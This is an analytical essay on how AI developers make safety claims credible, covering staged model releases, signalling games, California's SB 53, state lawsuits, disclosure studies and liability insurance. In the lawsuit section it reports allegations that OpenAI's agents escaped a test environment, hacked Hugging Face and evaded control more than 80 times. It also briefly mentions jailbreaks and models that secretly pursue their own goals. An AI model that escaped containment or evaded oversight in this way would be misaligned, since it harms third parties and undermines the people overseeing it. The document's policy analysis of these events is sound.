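Anthropic widened access in stages. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organizations to the preview. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. The US government then intervened over jailbreaks (prompts that get around such safeguards) but later reversed its position. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reported on 2 July that both models were available again.

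*Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who believed Anthropic had confirmed that none of the jailbreaks gave users an ability they couldn't get from many other models, including Chinese ones. This is weak evidence against the April claim, because rivals had three months to improve and the jailbreaks may not have unlocked everything the model could do. Anthropic had predicted in April that similar capabilities would soon spread.

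The later record counts against the idea that Mythos was a bluff, but it doesn't rule out commercial motives. The big improvement between AISI's two rounds of tests fits the critics' suspicion that Anthropic had announced an unfinished model. But in October 2026, long after its models were ready to sell, Anthropic was still restricting advanced hacking features to qualified security professionals, offering them in three tiers. A developer worried about misuse would do this, but it is also a convenient way to sell a specialized product.

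Government requests have since made restricted releases harder to interpret, because a developer that holds back a model at officials' request reveals little about its own priorities. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. It adds that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

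### Four games about restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a similar problem between states. They suppose that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it impose its will on other countries indefinitely. Adversaries that feared this might attack first, so Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince them that it would never use the advantage to threaten their survival.

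They answer with four simple games, one for each kind of cost that CSET distinguished. All four have the same steps:

1. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It sends a signal of size m.
2. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c.
3. If B does not attack, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive A gains V by doing so and a restrained A gains nothing. For B, this is worse than war.

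The games differ in when A has to pay m:

| Kind of cost | A's payoff if B attacks | Aggressive A's payoff if it exploits | A's payoff if it refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −c | V − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −c − m | V − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −c | V − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | −c − m | V − m | 0 |

A signal separates the two types if a restrained A sends it and an aggressive A doesn't. None of the four games produces this result in its basic form, because an aggressive A has too much to gain by copying the signal. Suppose c is 10 and V is 30. With a sunk or installment cost, a restrained A will accept a cost of up to c, or 10, to avoid a war. An aggressive A will accept up to c + V, or 40, because it also gets to exploit its advantage. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one.

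Tying hands and reducible costs can still protect B, because A loses m only if it exploits the advantage. An example of a reducible cost is money that A deposits with a third party and gets back if it keeps its promise. If m is at least V, which is 30 here, even an aggressive A does better not to exploit the advantage. Both types then send the signal and refrain, so B is safe without learning which type it faces.

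To get separation, Patell and Guest add one assumption. An aggressive A now loses r if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. Tying hands and reducible costs then separate the types if

m ≥ V + c and r ≥ c.

In the example, the penalty must be at least 40 and r at least 10. The aggressive state would then rather fight now than send the signal and face either the penalty or the risk of waiting. This condition is demanding because the state must prefer immediate war to holding an advantage it can't use. Sunk and installment costs don't separate the types even with the extra assumption.

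The games assume that A's type is fixed, but governments and their aims change. Patell and Guest therefore let a restrained A turn aggressive with probability p before it gets the advantage. If B loses L when exploited, its expected loss from waiting is pL, so B holds off only if p is at most c/L. With c at 10 and L at 200, B will accept at most a 5% chance that A turns aggressive. This calculation assumes that a newly aggressive A would exploit its advantage. A penalty greater than its gain would still deter it, so a change of type most weakens signals that only reveal present intentions.

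They also warn that penalties that look large today may become trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and more powerful. They are more optimistic when the adversary doubts that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because modest reassurance may then be enough.

### From states to companies

In the games, suppose A is a developer and B is a regulator that can block its models. A exploits its advantage by winning the regulator's trust and then releasing a model recklessly. The result for installment costs weakens CSET's reading of the original Claude delay, because if a reckless developer gains more from being trusted than a careful one does, it will be at least as willing to give up some revenue first. The earlier example of two developers with the same dangerous model avoids this problem only because the cautious developer values the delay for its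 own sake.

Companies should be easier to bind than states with a decisive advantage. A developer remains subject to courts and regulators, and its gain from a reckless release is limited, so a penalty can realistically exceed that gain. The loss from waiting is less predictable because it depends on competitors. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, treats release as a preemption game, in which each side may want to move before the other. Anthropic's first delay ended after a rival released a comparable product.

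Changes of type are a serious problem for companies too. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the promise and the credibility of its commitments. Anthropic still held back Mythos two months after withdrawing the promise.

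By August the two companies had swapped the roles they played in 2022. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

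### Why rivals discount a warning

A developer that finds evidence of danger may want its rivals to slow down too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, explains why they may not listen. It models two developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each developer decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

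A rival has to consider that the warning may be a trick, because a false alarm that slows the rival down helps the sender. Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger is real 10% of the time, and that an honest developer warns in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. If the rival trusts the developer to be honest, a warning implies a 47% chance that the danger is real. If the rival suspects that the developer would raise the alarm in half of all safe cases, the same warning implies only a 15% chance to the rival, whether or not the developer is actually honest.

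Selective disclosure can do the same damage without any false statement. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each with the error rates above, and shares only the most alarming result. Even when there is no danger, there is a 65% chance that at least one test will raise an alarm. The rival should again put the chance of real danger at about 15%, although the result it saw is genuine. This is the best-of-27 problem from Chatbot Arena, except that the developer picks its worst result instead of its best. Once a rival suspects this, it will also discount warnings from a developer that has shared everything.

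The model also produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each developer sets a high threshold for acting on a warning because it fears losing its place in the race. For example, each might start a safety project at a 30% risk if the other did the same, but only at 80% if it had to act alone. If evidence then showed a 60% risk, neither would start one, even if both believed the evidence.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. Developers could move closer to this by agreeing on the tests in advance, sharing every result and letting the rival repeat the tests. The paper also examines whether developers can manipulate existing warning systems, and offers a simplified way to score warnings. The method is based on a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, about models that secretly pursue their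 own goals.

OpenAI was well placed to check the Mythos warning, because GPT-5.5 also had strong hacking skills and could search for similar flaws. But OpenAI was not among Anthropic's launch partners. When Anthropic later began work on a shared scale for jailbreak severity, it named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its first collaborators. Fortune took OpenAI's absence as a possible sign of distrust between the two companies.

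## Penalties for false safety statements

A developer that warns about a model and holds it back loses sales whether or not the warning is true. A legal penalty for false statements can be more selective, because in principle only developers that misstate the facts pay it. California created such a penalty in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers that cross its compute threshold, but most of its duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must produce three kinds of document:

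- A safety framework, which the developer must publish and follow. It has to cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes and how it uses outside testers. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- A transparency report, which the developer must publish with each new model. This includes summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
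- A regular summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses internally. The developer doesn't publish this summary but sends it confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

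The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ban therefore doesn't cover an inflated coding score or an understated rate of everyday harmful answers, unless either misleads people about a risk on that scale.

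The full statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers that cross the compute threshold, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers responded to the bill's opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, adding the good-faith exception and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

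### What $1 million can deter

Suppose a false safety claim is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because it lets a model go on sale a few weeks earlier. A penalty of $1 million or $10 million wouldn't deter the claim even if detection were certain, because the developer would still come out at least $40 million ahead.

The state could seek several penalties, but it would have to prove 50 violations and win the maximum for each to cancel the gain. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a false claim repeated in five documents counts as one violation or five.

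The EU ties its maximum to the size of the company. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million. The same false claim stops being profitable once the chance of that fine passes 50/900, or about 6%:

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Chance of a fine needed to deter a $50 million claim |
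|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Certainty is not enough |
| SB 53, earlier draft | $10 million | Certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $3 billion | $90 million | 56% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $30 billion | $900 million | 6% |

These figures assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine and never fines an honest developer. If an honest developer faced a 2% risk of the same fine, the last figure would rise to about 8% under the audit condition from the first section.

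New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements in what developers submit to regulators (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*).

A penalty also requires someone to discover the false statement. Because lawmakers dropped the audits, California depends largely on insiders and on outsiders who read what developers publish. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it bars contracts that would prevent such reports. The ban removes one obstacle of the kind OpenAI's departing staff faced in 2024. The protection doesn't cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill.

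### Two allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice in 2026. In both cases, it compared what OpenAI did with the commitments in OpenAI's own framework.

The first allegation came in February and concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the Midas Project said this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's answer that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. It also called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the same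 documents and disagreed.

The second accusation came in September, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had failed at least three times to follow a new document it had published in May to meet its legal obligations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the document's system for rating each new model from tier 1 to tier 3 in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers in any category.

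OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It said the new document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The wording of OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports each side. OpenAI calls the document its framework under SB 53, which supports the Midas Project. But the company promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and doesn't define any for manipulation. A court might have to decide whether those qualifications allowed OpenAI to release three models without publishing any tiers.

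No court has ruled on either accusation. If the state proved one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each missing category separately would raise it to $12 million.

Anyone can check these accusations by comparing public documents. Neither involves a false measurement, which an outsider would find much harder to detect, so they are weak evidence of whether SB 53 deters developers from inflating their figures.

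### State suits under older laws

The largest cases against OpenAI rely on general consumer law, which long predates SB 53. Florida was the first state to sue, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

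In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). The states also argue that OpenAI deceived consumers. Neely (2026) points out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that to prove deception, the states have to show that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading, not that the model is dangerous. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

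California sued on 16 November over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. The state disputes what the company had told people about its precautions. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta alleges that:

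- OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed protections and missed signs that its agents had escaped.
- OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

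OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has decided whether OpenAI's statements were misleading.

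The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The nuisance claim concerns the danger of the testing itself, so OpenAI could lose on that claim even if all its statements were true.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so 10,000 violations would bring the total to $50 million. The number of violations could conceivably get that high if the court counts each misled customer as one, but not if it counts each misleading statement.

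The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Unlike a fixed fine, this remedy grows with the gain from a false claim, but it isn't enough by itself when detection is uncertain. A developer that earns $50 million from a false claim and has a 30% chance of losing the money still expects to keep $35 million. Adding a $1 million fine would deter the claim only if the chance of detection were above about 98%.

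An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than any of these payments by slowing testing and delaying its products. But that cost would depend on what the order required, not on how far OpenAI's statements were from the truth.

### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not said which products it is examining or whether it suspects deception.

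Under the FTC's test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa gives the example of a sales presentation promising that a company's agents run in contained environments. If the company had never tested the containment, the claim could be unlawful even if no agent had escaped.

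This rule could deter inflated reports earlier than a ban on falsehoods would. The FTC would need only the developer's records to show that the developer had no basis for a score, but it might have to repeat the test to prove the score false. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### What the SEC has punished

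The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements to investors, has actually brought cases over false claims about AI. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes the three that it filed in August and September 2026, after none in the first half of the year:

| Defendant | What the SEC alleges | Status in early November |
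|---|---|---|
| GenesisAI | The company's marketplace for AI models was never viable, and its customer waitlist did not exist | Settled, with a $50,000 civil penalty for the former chief executive |
| Cryptoaiml | The defendants advertised AI trading signals with 98% accuracy but had no real trading platform | Pending |
| TSAI Pro | The defendants promised guaranteed profits from AI trading bots that did not exist | Pending |

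Only the GenesisAI case has ended in a penalty. The former chief executive also agreed to give up gains from the conduct, with interest. According to the SEC, there was no trading from which the 98% accuracy figure could have been measured.

Proving that a product doesn't exist is much easier than proving that a real model scored 84% instead of the advertised 87%. A gap that small could come from a different harness, more attempts, or variation between runs. The SEC would also have to show that the difference mattered to investors. Cases about nonexistent products therefore give a leading developer little reason to fear a penalty for a small exaggeration.

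Investors can sue too. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. They expect the new transparency laws to help such plaintiffs by letting them compare a company's public promises with the more detailed records it must now produce. If they are right, a company that makes a false statement under SB 53 may lose more money to lawsuits that draw on its reports than to the $1 million penalty.

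### How liability rewards vague wording

A court can test a statement only if it is definite enough to be wrong. Pao and colleagues illustrate this with a suit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. Executives had said the cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a judge rejected the claims over the first phrase, which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat in the car as a safety driver, but let the claims over "Level 4" proceed because an engineering standard defines the term. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not establish that the companies had committed fraud.

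Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements where possible, because a court is less likely to measure it against a technical definition. They also advise companies to look for words such as "all" and "fully" in statements to investors. Part of this advice makes statements more accurate, since a company shouldn't say "all" when it means "most". But a company can also follow the advice by removing details that would let readers check a true claim.

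A larger penalty for false statements can discourage a developer with good test results from reporting them clearly. Suppose a clear account would earn the developer $10 million in customers' trust and a vague one would earn $7 million, but the clear account carries a 2% risk of a mistaken penalty. If the penalty is $1 million, that risk costs the developer $20,000 on average, so it does better to be clear. If the penalty is $900 million, the average cost rises to $18 million, which is more than the $3 million gained by being clear, so the developer does better to be vague.

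Vagueness also protects developers with bad results. If a specific false claim is worth $50 million to a developer and a vague version is worth $40 million, even a very large penalty on specific claims removes only $10 million of the benefit, because the developer can switch to the vague version. As with other cheap talk, readers then can't distinguish the dishonest developer from an honest one that is merely cautious.

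The good-faith exception reduces the pressure on honest developers to be vague. In the example with the $900 million penalty, a clear statement is worthwhile for a developer again once the risk of a mistaken penalty falls below a third of 1%. The exception also gives dishonest developers a defense, so they are less likely to be penalized too.

SB 53 has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A precise promise in a framework is therefore riskier than a precise statement about a test, and the developer decides how precise to make its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself partly by arguing that its framework was ambiguous. This suggests why a company's lawyers might not object to ambiguous wording, though it doesn't mean OpenAI chose such wording on purpose.

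### How much can readers check?

Three reviews have found that developers' safety documents are often hard to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Readers could directly verify only 21% of the claims (about 13) from the information released with them. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

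Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, points out that developers publish test results and conclude that a model isn't too dangerous, but often don't explain how the results support that conclusion. For example, OpenAI tested its o3 model on four sets of biology questions. o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, without saying what result would have changed its mind.

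Some of the scores were also too low. Results depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind gave a model several attempts at a test of AI research ability, its score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. A score that is too low on a test of dangerous capabilities understates what the model can do and makes it look safer, and poor elicitation can produce such a score without anyone reporting a false number.

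In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of twelve developers' published frameworks. For each important change, such as a new threshold or a weaker obligation, Zhu checked whether the developer's own summary of the revision disclosed it.

In the eight revisions that came with a summary, Zhu found 392 such changes:

| What the developer's summary revealed | Changes | Share |
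|---|---|---|
| The commitment or type of commitment, and the direction of the change | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or type of commitment, but not how it had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu therefore puts the share of undisclosed changes at 64% by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. By the strict standard, developers failed to disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Across all the revisions studied, including four by xAI that had no summary, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

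A measurable promise can become a vague one when a developer revises it. Google DeepMind's framework had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. DeepMind said in announcing the revision that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, but the new threshold referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number.

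These percentages depend on judgment. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a summary fully or only partly disclosed a change, which affects the 64% figure more than the 30% one. Repeating part of the coding with other models still showed that developers disclosed weakenings less often.

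### Did liability cause the vagueness?

None of these studies shows that the threat of penalties led developers to leave out their reasoning. Stein-Perlman published the review by June 2025, months before California enacted SB 53, so that law can't explain the omissions. Older consumer and securities laws might have encouraged caution, but Stein-Perlman didn't test this. Poor elicitation also has simpler explanations, such as a lack of time or skill.

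Zhu comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. By the strict standard, developers failed to disclose 60% of changes in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions afterward. The increase could be due to chance, and different developers revised their frameworks in the two periods. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause, but the data suggest that SB 53's duty to justify a revision didn't greatly improve disclosure.

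The direction of the undisclosed changes also has several possible explanations. A company might keep quiet about a weaker promise because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity. Zhu adds an innocent possibility, that the people who write the summaries are simply enthusiastic about the new measures.

Chaudhury measured how many claims readers can check but did not examine why developers wrote them that way. Liability could plausibly explain ambiguous wording. It less plausibly explains missing test details, which a developer may withhold to protect trade secrets or to keep future models from training on the questions.

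The advice from Cooley's lawyers is better evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that AI developers have acted on it. OpenAI's new framework is consistent with the company having done so, since OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements and qualified several of its commitments. But the science of measuring loss of control is immature, so OpenAI would have had reason to call its loss-of-control tiers exploratory even without any risk of a lawsuit.

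Some evidence suggests otherwise. In September 2026, with SB 53 in force and several investigations under way, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The rating was definite and unwelcome, but legally safe, since nobody was likely to sue OpenAI for overstating the danger.

A better test would track companies' statements before and after a change in their liability, and compare them with statements from similar companies that the change didn't affect. SB 53's revenue threshold could in principle allow this comparison, but very few developers with less than $500 million in revenue train models this large.

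### What required content can fix

The main reply to the worry that penalties encourage vagueness is that SB 53 also requires large developers to make safety disclosures. A large developer that leaves one of the ten required topics out of its framework, or releases a model without summarizing its risk assessments, faces the same maximum penalty as one that lies.

This reply addresses the concern that developers will stay silent better than the concern that they will be vague. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk but can choose how much detail to give. It can also redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction where it can and keeps the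 full version for five years. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts but doesn't require developers to discuss the subject there, so a cautious company can still avoid it.

More specific requirements would leave developers less room to be vague. For a test of biological risk, a developer might fill in a standard form with the test's name, the number of attempts, the model's score, the score of human experts, and the score at which it would have judged the model dangerous. The last item would fill the gap Stein-Perlman found in the o3 report. Chaudhury also proposes a disclosure standard to address the problems that made most of the 61 claims hard to check.

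With such a form, a developer could no longer replace a number with a reassuring sentence. A blank field would be an obvious violation, and a false number would be specific enough to penalize. Honest mistakes would also be easier to see, so a good-faith exception would matter more.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to the commitments in their frameworks and say whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment. SB 53 requires only a justification for the revision as a whole, which a developer can give without identifying the individual changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, but a general description can satisfy that too.

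Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, with every edit visible. Zhu checked one in full and found that it showed all five material changes, two of which Anthropic's written summaries didn't fully disclose. But Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision, and by the strict standard, the summary of that revision left 58 of the 86 material changes undisclosed.

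## Liability insurance as a price on safety claims

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance and leaving it to the insurers to judge how safe the developers are. The proposal relies on the fact that an insurer that believes a false safety report may lose a great deal of money, because it has to pay for the harm that the report played down, while a state agency that believes the same report loses no money of its own.

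### The insurer as examiner

Weil is responding to proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached Congress in July 2026, under which the largest developers would hire licensed private organizations to verify their safety work. Those organizations would depend on the developers for their fees. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it loses money on claims if it sets the premium too low. If it sets the premium too high, the developer goes to another insurer. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

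Suppose a policy covers a loss of $1 billion, and the developer reports a 1% yearly chance of that loss when its own evidence suggests 3%. Leaving out overheads and profit, the right premium is $30 million a year. An insurer that believes the report charges $10 million and loses an average of $20 million a year, so a test that exposes the gap is worth up to $20 million to the insurer.

The policy also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate, since the false report saves it $20 million in premiums on top of any revenue the report brings in from customers. Insurance raises b, the reward for an inflated report, so it strengthens deterrence only if the insurer's checks raise the cost of lying by more.

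Weil expects insurers to base premiums on a developer's training compute, its test results and how widely it deploys its models, and to charge more when a system is hard to evaluate. Under this pricing, a developer with good results would save money by reporting them precisely, whereas legal penalties can make vague wording safer. Policies would normally run for a year and cover the whole company. A large new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

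Employers buy insurance for workplace injuries at a price based on their estimated payroll, and the insurer adjusts the bill at the end of the year, when it knows the actual payroll. An insurer of AI developers could likewise set a price based on estimated compute or usage, then adjust it once the actual amount has been measured.

The insurer's incentive is limited by the developer's liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* cites the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law. Victims would then have to prove negligence. If they could do so in only half the cases, the insurer's expected payments would fall by half, and so would the extra premium for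 being unsafe.

### When a false application voids the cover

In many legal systems, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if the application contained a material misstatement, meaning one that would have changed the insurer's decision to sell the policy or the price it charged. The rules differ on whether the applicant must have intended to deceive. Because insurers can cancel in this way, they don't have to catch every false statement before selling a policy.

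In the example, the developer saves $20 million a year by lying, but has a 3% chance of needing the $1 billion. If v is the chance that the insurer discovers the lie after a loss and voids the policy, lying costs the developer 3% × v × $1 billion, or $30 million × v, on average. The lie is unprofitable if v is more than two thirds. For any true risk p and reported risk r, the condition is

v > 1 − r/p.

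A developer that reports a risk of 2.9% instead of 3% saves only $1 million but loses its whole cover if caught, so a 1-in-30 chance of discovery is enough to deter it. Because the developer loses the whole cover however small the lie, this sanction works best against the smallest lies, where most others are weakest. In practice, an insurer could rarely prove that a risk was 3% and not 2.9%, and a court might not consider the difference material.

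An insurer facing a $1 billion claim also has a strong reason to find something wrong with the application. If honest developers lose their cover with probability w, then v in the formula becomes v − w, as in the audit condition. Clear questions in the application reduce this risk because an honest developer can be surer that its answers are right.

Voiding a policy does little to deter a developer that couldn't have paid the damages anyway. If the developer in the example has only $200 million, losing its cover costs it at most 3% of that, or $6 million a year on average. Lying would still save it $20 million, even if discovery were certain. The victims would then have a claim against a bankrupt company. Many compulsory car insurance laws avoid this by making the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money from the driver. Weil doesn't specify which rule AI insurance should follow.

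A policy can also limit cover to one version of a model. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Under such a policy, a developer that had one version assessed and sold another, as Meta did with Maverick on Chatbot Arena, would not be covered for the version its customers used.

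Other policies reduce the consequences of lying. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, points out that directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, may cover claims that a company overstated its AI's capabilities. The insurer would then bear part of the cost of an inflated report. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives this cover for a safety problem that staff had reported internally, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. That would give executives a reason both to fix such problems and to keep them out of the records.

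### Guarantees and copyright indemnities

A seller can back a claim about its product by promising to pay if the product fails. The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that such a guarantee is cheap only for a seller whose product rarely fails. For example, a guarantee that pays $1,000 per failure costs the seller $10 per customer if the product fails 1% of the time and $100 if it fails 10% of the time. If customers will pay $50 more for a guaranteed product, the reliable seller gains $40 per customer by offering the guarantee and the unreliable seller loses $50.

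Grossman also explained why customers can learn from the absence of a guarantee. Once the sellers with the best products offer full guarantees, customers assume that the remaining products are worse. The best of the remaining sellers then offers a guarantee to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down to the worst.

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold something similar for AI since 2018. Munich Re and the insured company agree on a target accuracy or error rate for one defined use of a model, and the policy pays if the model does worse, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. This ties money to a figure for the model's performance in use rather than on a benchmark.

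AI developers themselves guarantee much less. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, but according to CSIS, these indemnities exclude death and injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks and harmful actions by AI agents. For such harms, developers' standard contracts typically limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months and include no performance warranty. Under these terms, a customer that pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million through a faulty agent can recover at most $2 million, and may recover nothing if its only complaint is poor performance.

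By Grossman's reasoning, developers may expect few copyright claims against their customers but be much less sure about other failures. A more innocent explanation is that the developer chooses the training data, which is the source of much of the copyright risk, while the customer decides what an agent may do and might become careless if someone else paid for the agent's mistakes. Since all four companies offer the copyright indemnity, it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

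These promises can be expensive. Anthropic's IPO prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance had not fully covered (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

### What insurers sell, and what they exclude

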